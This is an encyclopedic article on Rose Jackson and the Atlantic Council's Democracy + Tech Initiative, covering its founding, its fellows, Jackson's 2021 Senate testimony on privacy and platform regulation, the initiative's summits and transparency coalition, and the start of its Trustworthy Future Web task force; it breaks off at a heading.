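# Rose Jackson and the Atlantic Council's Democracy + Tech Initiative

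## How the initiative was founded and organised

The Democracy + Tech Initiative is a policy programme of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Its staff work on the rules that governments set for the internet, social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and on how those rules affect human rights and democracy at home and abroad. The Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a team of online investigators, launched the programme on June 17, 2021, with Rose Jackson, a former US diplomat and technology entrepreneur, as its head. Jackson has since left. Her earlier jobs did much to shape the programme's design, as did its unusual position within the DFRLab.

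### The Atlantic Council and DFRLab

Christian Herter and William L. Clayton founded the Atlantic Council in 1961 to keep North America and Europe working together as they had after the Second World War. The Council still favours close ties between the two. In its early years, its staff mostly published policy papers and polled Americans and Europeans about cooperation. Melvin Small of Wayne State University thought its real strength was its connections to influential policymakers, who used it as a place to meet informally. The Council now runs sixteen centres and programmes. It describes itself as nonpartisan, and its charter makes it independent of the US government and NATO.

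Foundations, companies, individuals and governments fund the Atlantic Council. Facebook and the British government were its leading donors in 2018, and Facebook again gave more than $1 million in 2021, the year the Council opened a programme on how to govern companies like Facebook. The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the Council received almost $21 million from foreign governments between 2019 and 2023, the highest recorded total for any US think tank. These figures are a fair reason to ask who pays for the initiative's work, but they don't show that a donor shaped its positions.

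The Atlantic Council started DFRLab in 2016. Graham Brookie, a former adviser at the White House and the National Security Council, became its director when the Atlantic Council made it a full centre. Its researchers do open-source investigation, using material that anyone can look at, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images, to find out who is behind an influence campaign or where an army is moving. They also teach the method, and in early 2019 the lab hired Andy Carvin, a pioneer of digital journalism, to oversee its training, according to DFRLab's *Andy Carvin named Senior Fellow at Digital Forensic Research Lab* (2019). By 2021 it was training more than 1,500 people, whom it calls "Digital Sherlocks", from 119 countries in a single year, according to *Digital Forensic Research Lab*, the Atlantic Council's annual account of the lab's work.

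Much of this work touched on politics before the lab had a policy programme. Its researchers documented the online coordination behind the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The lab was also a founding partner of the Election Integrity Partnership, according to Tech Policy Press' *Graham Brookie*, and with that group it published a long account of false and misleading claims aimed at US elections. But an investigator can show a government what happened on a platform without being able to say what the law should require of it. DFRLab had begun to move towards that question by hiring Emerson Brooking, an author and defence analyst, to lead work on the policy uses of its research, as described in DFRLab's *Emerson T. Brooking named Resident Fellow at Digital Forensic Research Lab*. DFRLab's page about the initiative's fellows also lists commentary from before the launch on the Indian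 government's new internet rules, the Myanmar military's control of internet access, and a congressional hearing with the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google.

### Jackson's route to the lab

Jackson studied international relations and economics at Wheaton College in Massachusetts and took a master's degree in Kenya as a Rotary scholar. According to the Atlantic Council's *Rose Jackson*, the fullest account of her career after that, she advised parties, parliaments and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as human rights groups) in East and Southern Africa. She did this with the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad. During the Libyan uprising of 2011 she worked in Benghazi as an adviser and political analyst to the International Organization for Migration. An older Atlantic Council page, *Democracy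 + Tech Initiative*, goes further and credits her with leading humanitarian and political development programmes in Libya and East Africa.

Jackson advised Senator Chris Coons on foreign policy and national security, and then became chief of staff of the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor under President Obama. The Council's biography lists no other State Department post, so "former diplomat" presumably refers to this one. She next led a project at the Open Society Foundations, a network of grant-making foundations, for a presidential transition on reforming US support for foreign armies and police. She then founded and ran Beacon, a company whose platform used data and marketing technology to make it easier for people to take part in civic and political life.

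Jackson's next role was director of policy at DFRLab, according to *Rose Jackson*, an undated biography on the law and national security website Just Security. The biography does not mention the initiative, which suggests that it was written before the launch.

By then Jackson had worked in Congress, in the foreign policy bureaucracy, for a foundation, at a start-up and with activists abroad. Those are roughly the groups that the initiative was meant to bring together. At the launch, Brookie said that her experience suited her to "connect siloed yet interdependent communities".

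### The launch and the five aims

The initiative's founding document is a 2021 press release from DFRLab, *Atlantic Council’s Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative*. In it, DFRLab argued that "connective technologies", the tools through which people communicate and get information, were now everywhere, and that how governments use, promote and regulate them had become central to the international order. Many states were taking an increasingly forceful authoritarian approach, and DFRLab saw no equally coherent democratic approach that governments could act on. Jackson called the situation "the greatest challenge to universal rights since the Cold War".

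Jackson attributed part of the difficulty to the separation between experts on domestic technology rules and experts on foreign policy, two communities she wanted to connect. The initiative therefore set out to examine how these tools are "funded, built, and governed", and what this means for the survival of democratic societies that respect rights. A programme on governance alone could confine itself to legislators and regulators, but including funding and building also brings in investors, donors, engineers and product managers, who make many of the decisions before any regulator sees the result.

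DFRLab gave the initiative five aims:

- to put human rights and democracy at the centre of debates about technology and policy;
- to influence what happens next, looking past the controversies of the moment;
- to make sure that decisions about global technology take account of people and interests around the world;
- to connect communities and issues that government, industry and civil society had been handling separately;
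- to bring forward a diverse new generation of leaders whose expertise crosses these fields.

Most of these aims describe a way of working. They don't show whether the initiative would favour, for example, breaking up large platforms or leaving them whole, and they are so broad that it would be hard to fail to meet them. The release included no measurable targets for the aims and no details of funders or budget. The Council repeated the aims almost word for word when it advertised for a new director in December 2024.

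The initiative held its first public event, an interview with Katherine Maher, on June 22, 2021, at 360/OS, DFRLab's annual public conference. Maher had until recently run the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns Wikipedia. The event page, the Atlantic Council's *A conversation with Katherine Maher* (2021), lists only Maher and her interviewer, Brandy Zadrozny of NBC News, but the Council's annual account of DFRLab's work in 2021 also lists Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube.

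### The nonresident fellows

The initiative tried to bring separate communities together largely by recruiting nonresident fellows, outside experts who keep their main jobs elsewhere and lend a think tank their knowledge and their name. In the launch release, DFRLab called its first cohort "the embodiment of the Initiative's approach". The idea was that specialists on human rights, China, artificial intelligence and online harm rarely dealt with one another, so a programme could recruit some of each and have them work as one group. The cohort also included former officials, diplomats and technology executives, as well as people then working inside companies on harm to users.

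People at the initiative came from varied backgrounds. Charley Johnson had co-founded the Center for Digital Development at the US Agency for International Development and later led a project against disinformation at the research organisation Data & Society (Atlantic Council, *Charley Johnson*). Konstantinos Komaitis had worked in internet policy and written a book on the regulation of domain names (Lawfare, *Konstantinos Komaitis*). Katie Harbath had spent ten years at Facebook, where she built and led a thirty-person elections team (Atlantic Council, *Katie Harbath*). Shirley Hargis had more than a decade of experience with the politics of mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong (Bush China Foundation, *Shirley Hargis*).

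Some of the fellows may have joined after the launch, since none of the four biographies gives a joining date. Harbath and Hargis are listed as fellows of DFRLab, with no mention of the initiative. The evidence is stronger for Maher, who was a fellow at the time of the launch. The Council's account of 2021 includes her among the initiative's fellows, though the Atlantic Council's *Katherine Maher* now lists her as a former fellow.

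DFRLab said that the fellows would drive "insight and action as a combined community", but did not specify duties, a meeting schedule or planned publications. The fellowship led to a staff job for at least one of them, Komaitis, who by October 2024 was a resident senior fellow and wrote regularly for the initiative on internet governance.

### Who founded it

DFRLab is best described as the initiative's founder, and Jackson as its leader from the day of the launch. She very probably also shaped its design as the lab's director of policy. DFRLab wrote in June 2021 that it was launching the initiative and that Jackson led it, and the event page for the Maher interview divides the credit the same way. In the transcript published with the Atlantic Council's *Scaling trust on the web* (2023), the report of an expert task force, Jackson said that "we started the Democracy and Tech Initiative just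 over two years ago". That "we" could mean Jackson and her team, or DFRLab as a whole. At the same event, Frederick Kempe, the Council's president, credited her with initiating the task force, but described her role in the initiative as leading its team.

The Atlantic Council's biography page, *Graham Brookie*, gives 2019 as the year the policy practice called the Democracy + Tech Initiative launched. The press release and Jackson's remark both point to 2021, and a release from the day of the launch is better evidence than a line in a biography. The earlier date may refer to policy work that DFRLab did before that work had a name, but the page does not explain the date.

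The initiative was part of DFRLab for its first three years. Jackson came to represent it publicly, and in December 2021 she testified before the US Senate on the need to connect separate debates about technology.

### The reorganisation of 2024

On May 21, 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) announced that it was grouping its technology work as the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, or ACtech. The group has five members:

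- DFRLab;
- the Democracy + Tech Initiative;
- the GeoTech Center, which works on emerging technologies such as AI and on their geopolitical effects;
- the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which works on cybersecurity and conflict;
- the Capacity Building Initiative, a new unit that took over the training schemes of the others, DFRLab's Digital Sherlocks among them.

Brookie moved up to vice president to coordinate all five. Carvin, whom DFRLab had hired for training, and Brooking, whom it had hired for policy, became the lab's directors. Jackson continued to lead the Democracy + Tech Initiative.

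This formally moved the initiative out of DFRLab and placed it alongside, but the Council did not describe the new arrangement consistently. In September 2024, DFRLab's *Atlantic Council names Mark Scott as Senior Resident Fellow* (2024) announced the appointment of Scott, until then chief technology correspondent at POLITICO. Its headline places the initiative within DFRLab, while its closing description places the two side by side in ACtech. Either way, the initiative came under Brookie, who was both senior director of DFRLab and vice president for the whole group.

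Scott was to work from Europe on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and its Digital Markets Act, which targets the market power of the largest technology companies. He was also to study AI governance and help other countries write digital policy. A few months later the Council said the team had "at least six global staff".

### Jackson's departure

The Scott announcement of September 4, 2024 quotes Jackson as director. On December 24, a job board carried the Atlantic Council's advert for the post, *Director, Democracy + Tech Initiative, Digital Forensic Research Lab* (2024), with a salary of $160,000 to $210,000. The Council wrote that "after four years building the first phase" it wanted someone to lead the next and start immediately. The advert does not mention Jackson or state whether the post was already empty. The vacancy was still open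 early in 2025, since another copy of the advert gives a deadline of March 13, 2025.

By September 2026, the Council's page on Jackson listed her as "Former Director". DFRLab's biography, *Rose Jackson*, still describes her as the current director, but it is evidently out of date, since its newest item is from June 2024.

This evidence does not establish even the year she left. The December 2024 advert does not settle it, because employers advertise posts both before and after their holders leave. No announcement of her departure has been found, nor has the name of a successor or her next employer.

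The initiative continued, but a later version of its DFRLab page lists only Brookie under "Leadership" and no director for the initiative itself. The Council's DFRLab page, whose newest item dates from September 2026, lists no vacancies, so it is unclear whether the Council filled the directorship or let it lapse. The initiative now has a further layer of management above it. The Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* lists her as senior director of the Technology Programs, overseeing all five. She previously worked on AI policy in the US government, at the National Science Foundation and the White House science office. The Atlantic Council's advert for the senior director's post describes it as the most senior ACtech role in Washington, working with the vice president, so deBlanc-Knowles and Brookie appear to share the oversight. The initiative also still has research staff, including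 Iria Puyosa. According to the Atlantic Council's *Iria Puyosa*, she leads its work on AI governance and on the human rights effects of technology, including surveillance and digital repression.

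## The case for joining technology policy to foreign policy

Jackson gave the fullest account of the initiative's thinking in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on December 9, 2021, almost six months after the launch. The hearing was about the algorithms that decide which posts and videos people see on social media, and most of the discussion concerned American users and companies. Jackson argued that the subject was also a foreign policy issue, because the United States had so few rules for its own technology companies that other governments, some of them authoritarian, were writing them instead.

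### From advertising to national security

The argument begins with how platforms earn money. In *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson*, Jackson (2021) traced many online harms to advertising that depends on collecting as much as possible about each person and then aiming messages at them, though she did not object to advertising as such. Companies that earn money this way have a reason to keep people on their platforms, because they learn more about people who use them more. Jackson cited an Aspen Institute estimate that digital advertising was worth about $356 billion in 2020, with Google, Facebook and Amazon taking almost two-thirds of it. Thousands of lesser-known companies, called data brokers, also repackaged personal data and sold it to almost anyone, from shoe companies to foreign intelligence agencies. All of this was legal because the United States had no comprehensive privacy law.

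Jackson described three kinds of harm: the loss of privacy, the spread of harmful content by algorithms, and the erosion of the shared facts that democracy needs. She thought they were connected, since personal data can be used to aim a false story at the people most likely to believe it. But Congress deals with them separately. The Judiciary committees handle competition, the Foreign Relations committees handle technological rivalry with China, and the Intelligence committees look at foreign influence campaigns. Two days before Jackson testified to a Commerce subcommittee, a Finance subcommittee had held a hearing on data brokers. She said federal agencies divide the work in much the same way.

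Jackson then turned from Washington to other countries. The internet is one connected system, and American companies already followed many foreign laws on privacy and content. These laws sometimes gave Americans better protection and sometimes undermined their rights, but Americans had no vote on them. China and Russia were promoting a model in which each government controls its own part of a divided network. Jackson argued that the two countries gain when democracies adopt conflicting rules, because there is then no common alternative to that model. She concluded that the lack of clear rules at home was "a foreign policy weakness and a national security threat".

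According to the printed record of the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), Senator Tammy Baldwin asked Jackson about the Russian influence campaign aimed at Wisconsin voters in 2016. Jackson answered that privacy rules would limit the Russian state's ability to target her according to her "predilections". By this reasoning, a consumer protection law would also be a defence against a foreign government. Jackson later told the subcommittee's chairman, Ben Ray Luján, that Americans had paid fair attention to surveillance by their own government but had left commercial data open to anyone who wanted to influence them.

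This is the strongest part of the case. If a foreign agency can buy data about Americans, a limit on selling it should help, whatever other countries do. Such a limit would not stop a foreign state from stealing the data, although there would be less to steal if companies collected less.

The claim about disagreement among democracies is less well supported. Jackson gave many examples of governments tightening their control of the internet, but none in which a dispute between democracies, such as the United States and the EU, had led a third country to follow China. Those governments might have tightened control even if the United States had had a privacy law.

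### The foreign laws

Jackson's favourite example was the European Union, whose privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had become a model for countries from Brazil to Kenya. She said most US companies already complied with it or with similar laws but generally did not offer Americans the same protections.

She had even higher hopes for two European bills, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act. Together, she said, they were the most significant attempt in history at comprehensive technology rules that respect rights. Jackson said the DSA would make platforms tell users what determines the content recommended to them and let them opt out of recommendations based on personal data. Platforms would also have to share data with regulators and qualified researchers. She expected the bills to pass within a year, though she warned that the European Parliament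 was considering some troubling provisions. The DSA has since become law.

She was much more critical of three other allies. Britain and Canada were considering bills that would require companies to look for and remove "harmful" speech, a category she thought poorly defined. Australia had already passed such a law, which gave companies 24 hours to remove content after someone flagged it. The law also let a government authority order removals, and Jackson said that neither companies nor users had any recourse. She also argued that a company penalized for leaving up bad content but not for taking down good content will remove too much. She based this on a list of empirical studies compiled by Daphne Keller, and added that the automated filters companies rely on do little to reduce harm offline.

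India had gone further. Its new rules required platforms to take down content at a ministry's request and to keep staff in the country to handle these requests. If the company refused, those employees could be criminally prosecuted. The rule works because a company in California can contest an order for months, but will probably give in quickly if one of its employees could go to prison. Jackson compared it with events in Russia less than three months earlier, when threats against local staff led Google and Apple to remove an opposition party's app. Dean Eckles, a marketing professor at MIT and a fellow witness, raised the same kind of law when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about TikTok, and said he did not know how to deal with it.

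Most of the bad laws on Jackson's list came from democracies, which complicates the contrast between democracies and authoritarian states. If every democracy had agreed on the Australian approach, they would have been united but, by her own standard, wrong. She wanted democracies to agree on rules that respect rights, which is much harder than getting them to agree on just any rules.

Her last foreign example was China's Digital Silk Road, which was putting billions of dollars into digital infrastructure abroad, including cables and equipment. About half of humanity was still offline, and Jackson expected many of these people to first connect through state-owned networks shaped by authoritarian governments. She also pointed to the international bodies that set technical standards, including those for AI. At the time, a Russian and an American were competing to lead the International Telecommunication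 Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Her description of the problem is fair, but her main recommendations do little about it, because none of them would pay for a network in a country that is choosing between a Chinese supplier and no supplier.

### The five recommendations

Jackson asked Congress for three things and the Biden administration for two:

1. Congress should pass a comprehensive federal law on privacy and data protection.
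2. Congress should create and fund a new bureau for online privacy, data security and related abuses at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main regulator of the technology industry.
3. Congress should pass laws that make platforms more transparent and accountable, and that narrow the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows.
4. The White House should name one person to lead a single technology policy, covering both foreign and domestic questions.
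5. The administration should give technology a larger place in US diplomacy.

Jackson put the privacy law first because it would change the incentives behind the other problems. She wanted every American to be able to control what data companies collect, how they use it and who can see it. She did not say whether the federal law should override stronger state laws. Jessica González, another witness and co-head of the advocacy group Free Press Action, insisted that it should not.

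The case for a new bureau rested on staffing numbers. The FTC had about 1,100 full-time employees, down from 1,746 in 1979, while Facebook alone had nearly 60,000. The House of Representatives had already included money for the bureau in its version of the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's spending bill.

Jackson was more cautious about transparency than many of her allies. She said that almost everyone in technology policy favoured it but few could say what it should mean, and that disclosure without accountability could produce a "bottomless pit of data". She announced a coalition to work out common definitions. In written answers after the hearing, she advised Congress to let regulators decide which data companies must provide, so that the requirements could change with the technology.

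She and González also disagreed about who should get access. For sensitive data, Jackson would accept only researchers affiliated with a registered non-profit that has proven expertise and publishes its methods. González wanted to also admit journalists, freelancers and community leaders if they agreed to follow the rules. Jackson's definition would protect privacy better but favour established organisations such as DFRLab, which she told the senators was among the affected research groups.

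The White House post would put this argument into practice. Jackson wanted the official to answer jointly to the National Security Council, the National Economic Council, the Domestic Policy Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. One person would then be responsible for security, trade, domestic law and science, with human rights at the centre. The obvious risk, which Jackson did not discuss, is that an official who answers to four bodies would have little authority over any of them.

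The evidence shows what happened after the hearing for only the fifth recommendation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had announced a new bureau for technology diplomacy shortly before the hearing, and Jackson urged Congress to give it enough money and authority. By May 2024 the bureau was operating and the State Department had published a strategy for this work. The other four recommendations appear in the hearing record only as proposals. The record does not show what Congress or the White House had done about them by late 2026, so they cannot be counted as successes or failures.

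### How senators and other witnesses responded

Nextgov's *Senate Hearing Tackles Harms Caused by Social Media Algorithms* singled out Jackson as the witness who warned about foreign policy and national security. Most senators asked her about other topics, such as competition, discrimination and the design of algorithms. Luján took up her main argument only in the last minutes, when he said that other countries, especially the Europeans, were defining the rules and that it would be a terrible mistake for the United States not to engage more. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought Congress could learn from the DSA but should not wait for it.

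Eckles, a former Facebook scientist, challenged the first step of the argument. He testified that large platforms look beyond short-term attention when they rank posts, using surveys and predictions of which clicks people will later regret. He saw no clear evidence that ranking does more harm than good. In one leaked experiment, Facebook compared its usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The newest-first feed made more money but had harmful effects. If Facebook had cared only about immediate advertising revenue, it would presumably have switched.

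The experiment makes it harder to believe that so many online harms have a single root cause. One experiment does not rule out the business model as a cause, though, since a company may accept less money today to keep its users for longer. Jackson's best reply is that data brokers can sell personal information whatever order the posts appear in. This preserves the case for a privacy law, including the national security argument, but does not support the broader theory about advertising and outrage.

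James Poulos of the conservative Claremont Institute rejected the diagnosis. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he said that the main purpose of algorithms was to control people, and that US security agencies and technology companies were together building a "social credit system". He proposed a legal right to buy powerful computer chips and hold bitcoin. He offered little evidence about the purpose of algorithms, and bitcoin seems unlikely to stop anyone from selling location data. But his warning against letting the federal government decide what counts as harm is close to Jackson's complaint about the British and Canadian bills. She told Luján that laws should address how platforms work and leave content alone. The two still disagreed about whether a stronger federal regulator would protect citizens or threaten them.

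Senator Mike Lee worried about the cost to American companies. Large firms can afford lawyers and compliance teams, he said, so regulation can protect them from new competitors. Eckles agreed that this had happened in Europe, where there was evidence that the GDPR had increased consolidation because many firms stopped dealing with all but the biggest companies. That evidence counts against Jackson's use of the GDPR as a model. She could answer that most US companies already comply with it and would face little extra cost from an American version, but this would not apply to a small firm that has never had European customers. Jackson knew the position of small firms well. She had told the senators that her own start-up had no real choice but to advertise through Facebook and Google. Eckles did not think exempting small companies was the solution, because some of them treat personal data worst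 of all. He wanted lawmakers to write clearer rules than Europe's.

Senator Brian Schatz feared that American controls could set a precedent for a country such as Kyrgyzstan to impose authoritarian controls of its own. Jackson's distinction between mechanisms and content gives her a reasonable answer, since a censor has little use for a law that limits data collection. Schatz's other concern is harder to answer. He said that the number of complaints about technology companies overwhelmed Congress and that comprehensive bills kept failing, so he preferred to address the problem piece by piece. Jackson believed that single measures would not work because the problems were connected. She may be right about that and still misjudge what Congress will pass, since every connection brings in another committee and another group of opponents. But Congress could pass her recommendations one at a time,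 and she told the subcommittee that she did not want complexity to become an excuse for doing nothing.

Critics could also object that the language of human rights is a cover for American interests, though this did not come up at the hearing. Jackson gave some grounds for the suspicion by writing about US leadership and global competitiveness as well as rights. DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021), published the day after the hearing, described control over data rules as one of the era's most significant expressions of power. An official in a country considering a Chinese network could reasonably take this for a sales pitch.

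Jackson could reply that she made nearly all her demands of Washington and American companies, that her preferred model was European, and that she criticised allies by the same standard as rivals. I think this answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it leaves open who gets a say. DFRLab called for coordination with vulnerable communities abroad, but none of the five recommendations explains how those communities would influence a decision in Congress.

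### The argument in 2024

On May 6, 2024, Blinken presented the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* at a conference in San Francisco. Its central idea was "digital solidarity", which includes mutual help for victims of cyberattacks and other digital harms. *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank, described the approach as multilateral and centred on human rights. Jackson had requested something similar in 2021, but this does not show that she influenced the strategy, because Blinken had announced the new bureau before she testified.

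A week later, Jackson and her colleagues published a markup of the strategy, with experts' comments attached to passages of the government's text. DFRLab's *GeoTech Center* dates it to May 13 and lists her among seven authors. In the introduction, the team wrote that much would depend on how specific the new bureau became, and on how it worked with the rest of the government, allies and industry. The team broadly supported the policy, but this was again the problem of divided responsibility. They also wrote that the Atlantic Council's own technology programmes advanced nearly every element of the strategy, so the markup was more a commentary by sympathetic insiders than an independent review.

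Two weeks later, on May 27, Jackson spoke at a United Nations forum in Geneva about connectivity, human rights and the future of the internet, alongside ministers and national regulators. DFRLab published her comments on June 3 as *Remarks at the International Telecommunication Union's World Summit on the Information Society* (Jackson 2024). The forum marked twenty years since the original summit, which governments held in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Together with an AI conference held the same week, it drew more than 8,000 participants from 160 countries, according to the ITU's *Chair's Summary*.

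Both the place and the topic were connected to Jackson's 2021 testimony. In it, she named the ITU as one of the bodies where authoritarian governments were seeking influence, and warned that whoever connects the half of humanity still offline will help decide what rights people have online. In Geneva she could raise the subject with some of the officials who make those decisions.

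## How the summits, task force and coalitions worked

In Geneva, Jackson spoke at a meeting organised by a United Nations agency. DFRLab and the initiative also ran their own meetings, hoping to get officials, companies and activists to deal with one another. The lab held a public summit and a forum for governments. The initiative helped to start a coalition on transparency and convened a task force of experts. The task force left the fullest record of how such work was done.

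### The public summit

DFRLab's 360/OS summit is older than the initiative. DFRLab (2021) called the June 2021 edition its fourth annual summit, so the series probably began in 2018, about three years before Jackson's programme. The initiative could therefore start with the lab's existing audience. The interview with Katherine Maher that opened the initiative's programme was part of "The World in Motion", an online conference held from June 22 to 25 that focused on human rights and democracy after much of life had moved online.

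The 2022 summit took place in Brussels on June 6 and 7, the first in person since the pandemic. Its theme was "Contested Realities | Connected Futures". The Atlantic Council's *360/Open Summit* (2022) described countries as struggling to agree on a shared set of facts while autocrats tried to discredit collective action. The programme, listed in the Council's *Session list* (2022), was close to what Jackson had told the Senate six months earlier. One panel dealt with global competition over technology policy and another with NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Others covered elections, investment in democratic technology and harm in augmented reality.

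Blinken spoke there with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. According to the Atlantic Council, DFRLab shared that session with RightsCon, a human rights and technology conference held only online that year. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, compared harsh crackdowns on online spaces to COVID-19 lockdowns. In a conversation summarised in the Atlantic Council's *360/OS Contested Realities*, Tang said governments should instead develop "vaccines" against false information, and that the best one was to teach people digital skills. The lab also brought in about eighty of its Digital Sherlocks from more than forty countries, fewer than the hundred or more it had announced.

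In 2023 DFRLab took its sessions to two other organisations' conferences, RightsCon in San José, Costa Rica, from June 5 to 8, and NATO's Riga StratCom Dialogue in Latvia. In Riga the lab planned to talk with European partners about Russian information operations and how to withstand them, according to the Atlantic Council. In Costa Rica it met human rights groups, and most of the technology policy sessions were there.

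Jackson's panel in Costa Rica discussed transparency reports, in which platforms publish figures on how they moderate content. A bill in the British parliament was about to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, make such reports compulsory, and an Ofcom official moderated the panel. According to the Atlantic Council's *Activists and experts assemble in Costa Rica to protect human rights* (2023), Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch said that regulators, journalists, academics and ordinary users need different things from a report. Jackson said harm in the least protected places was "the beta test for what will show up in your backyard". She urged the British to consult experts from outside the rich countries and to consider how undemocratic governments could misuse similar rules.

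Ofcom was working on a domestic law, and Jackson told one of its officials what effects the law might have abroad. This is a good example of what the initiative was for. It is unknown whether Ofcom changed anything as a result.

DFRLab also held a private session on the African Union's Digital Transformation Strategy, which was approaching its mid-term review. Policymakers, rights groups and technology specialists from across Africa looked for ways to give human rights a larger place in the strategy. They agreed that trusted bodies, such as national watchdog agencies, could help experts and civil society communicate with politicians. They left more detailed recommendations for later gatherings, so the session produced contacts and an agenda but no published proposals.

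The 2023 summit is the most recent one DFRLab lists among the initiative's events. The list may be incomplete, so the series may have continued after that.

### The forum for governments

360/StratCom is a separate annual event, mainly for officials of allied governments, and much of it is closed to the public. DFRLab described one edition as a series of private online roundtables, workshops and training sessions on countering influence operations.

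The 2021 edition ran from December 6 to 8, alongside President Biden's Summit for Democracy, and was more open. Civil society leaders and company representatives joined the officials for private and public sessions. According to the Atlantic Council's *360/StratCom 2022* (2022), the speakers included activists from Hong Kong and Russia as well as tech ambassadors, diplomats whom some governments appoint to deal with technology. The next edition was a one-day online event on December 7, 2022. Canada's deputy foreign minister and a US deputy national security adviser discussed the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments that Canada then chaired.

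Officials may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders then cannot judge what they achieved. The 2021 forum did have one visible result, a new coalition that Jackson presented in a public session on the first day.

### The Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency

Three days before she told senators that few people could say what transparency should mean, Jackson made the same point at 360/StratCom. In the Atlantic Council's *Inside a new effort to define and promote tech transparency* (2021), she named four partners in the effort besides DFRLab, and said there were others:

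- the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies, investors, academics and civil society work together;
- the Partnership for Countering Influence Operations at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank;
- the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, based in Britain;
- the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.

The coalition was one of several under Tech for Democracy, a Danish government programme. Denmark had launched the programme as a contribution to Biden's summit, according to DIIS's *Tech for democracy*.

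The panel that followed explained why a definition mattered. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative said that overly formal rules would lead companies to tick boxes and publish little of use, while vague rules might produce a flood of unusable data, some of it personal, which Jackson also warned the Senate about. Alicia Wanless of Carnegie reported that her team had conducted fifty-five interviews and reviewed two hundred documents, and found that people often confused "transparency reporting" with "data sharing." She used the first term for regularly publishing totals, such as the number of posts removed, and the second for giving researchers the raw data. The distinction matters because a law can require companies to publish totals without giving anyone the means to check them.

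Shashank Mohan of the Centre for Communication Governance in India said that Indian law did not require the state to disclose its orders to take down content. He wanted platforms to publish the actual orders, redacted where necessary. This was a useful point because the debate was mostly about companies, and a report that covers only a platform's decisions would leave out the government's part in them. Jackson's list of bad laws included India's takedown rules.

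The coalition began work in February 2022. Brainbox, a think tank and consultancy in New Zealand, handled the daily work and described how the coalition was run in *The year in review and plans for the future* (2022). DFRLab was one of ten civil society organisations, from six countries, on the steering group. The steering group chose an advisory group that included staff of Google, Meta and TikTok as well as regulators and international bodies. By the end of the year the coalition had about seventy experts and institutions as members. None had to endorse what it published, which let it move quickly but meant that nobody could present its papers as the members' agreed view.

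Much of the first year went into setting up. Brainbox reported more than a hundred online meetings, a website and a shared calendar. It also drew up a list of thirteen kinds of transparency, from outside audits to disclosure by governments. The most direct attempt to influence policy was a briefing for the European Commission on carrying out audits under the DSA.

The coalition's main product was an online portal. Brainbox led its design and development alongside the Global Network Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tom Barraclough*, and DFRLab advised on it and previewed it in Costa Rica. The portal was meant to gather transparency reports, policy documents and analysis in one place, with a register of the organisations involved. Users could link entries, so someone looking up an organisation would also find its projects and reports.

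Jackson described the coalition in 2021 as a year-long effort, and in late 2022 it had funding only until the following June. It was still active in April 2024, when it held an online event with the Global Network Initiative on transparency outside the rich countries (Ross 2024, *Event Summary*). Members evidently still found it worth their time, though the event is little evidence of the coalition's effect on companies or laws.

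#### Counting moderators by language

The largest platforms' first reports under the DSA, published in late 2023, were an early test of whether disclosure was useful. They included figures on the staff who moderate content in the EU's official languages. Jackson analysed these figures with her DFRLab colleagues Konstantinos Komaitis and Jacqueline Malaret. In DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), they argued that moderators' command of local languages and nuance can affect safety, rights and democracy around the world. A moderator without this knowledge may miss a threat or delete a harmless joke.

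But the numbers were hard to compare. Tech Policy Press' *First transparency reports under Digital Services Act are difficult to compare* attributed this to the lack of even a rough template. Google, for example, warned that its figures did not represent the number of moderators hired for each language, so readers could not safely compare YouTube's figure with another company's. The coalition had set out to prevent such problems by settling definitions, but companies published their figures before it had done so. The figures were also little help to anyone worried about moderation in Burmese or Amharic, which are not EU languages.

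The EU has since standardised these reports. Platforms had to publish the first standardised reports in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). This deals with part of the problem, but there is no evidence that the DFRLab analysis or the coalition caused the change.

### The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web

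The initiative announced its largest project, the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web, on December 8, 2022, the day after that year's 360/StratCom. Jackson initiated the task force, and Kat Duffy, a senior fellow at DFRLab, directed it. In the Atlantic Council's *DFRLab Democracy + Tech Initiative launches Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web* (2022), Jackson said the aim was to move from a reactive agenda to a proactive one.

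Duffy later explained the timing by pointing to a period of about seven weeks in late 2022 when Elon Musk took over Twitter, a large cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, the DSA came into force and the public got its first real look at generative AI. People in her field were overwhelmed, she said, and she wanted to gather experts experienced enough to tell lasting changes from fads.

Jackson gave a slightly different reason at the launch of the final report. According to the Atlantic Council's transcript, she said that she still believed governments must set the rules, but that technology was changing faster than they could write them, so the initiative had looked for things that companies and outside experts could do in the meantime. In her Senate testimony, she had relied much more on legislation.

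#### Who took part

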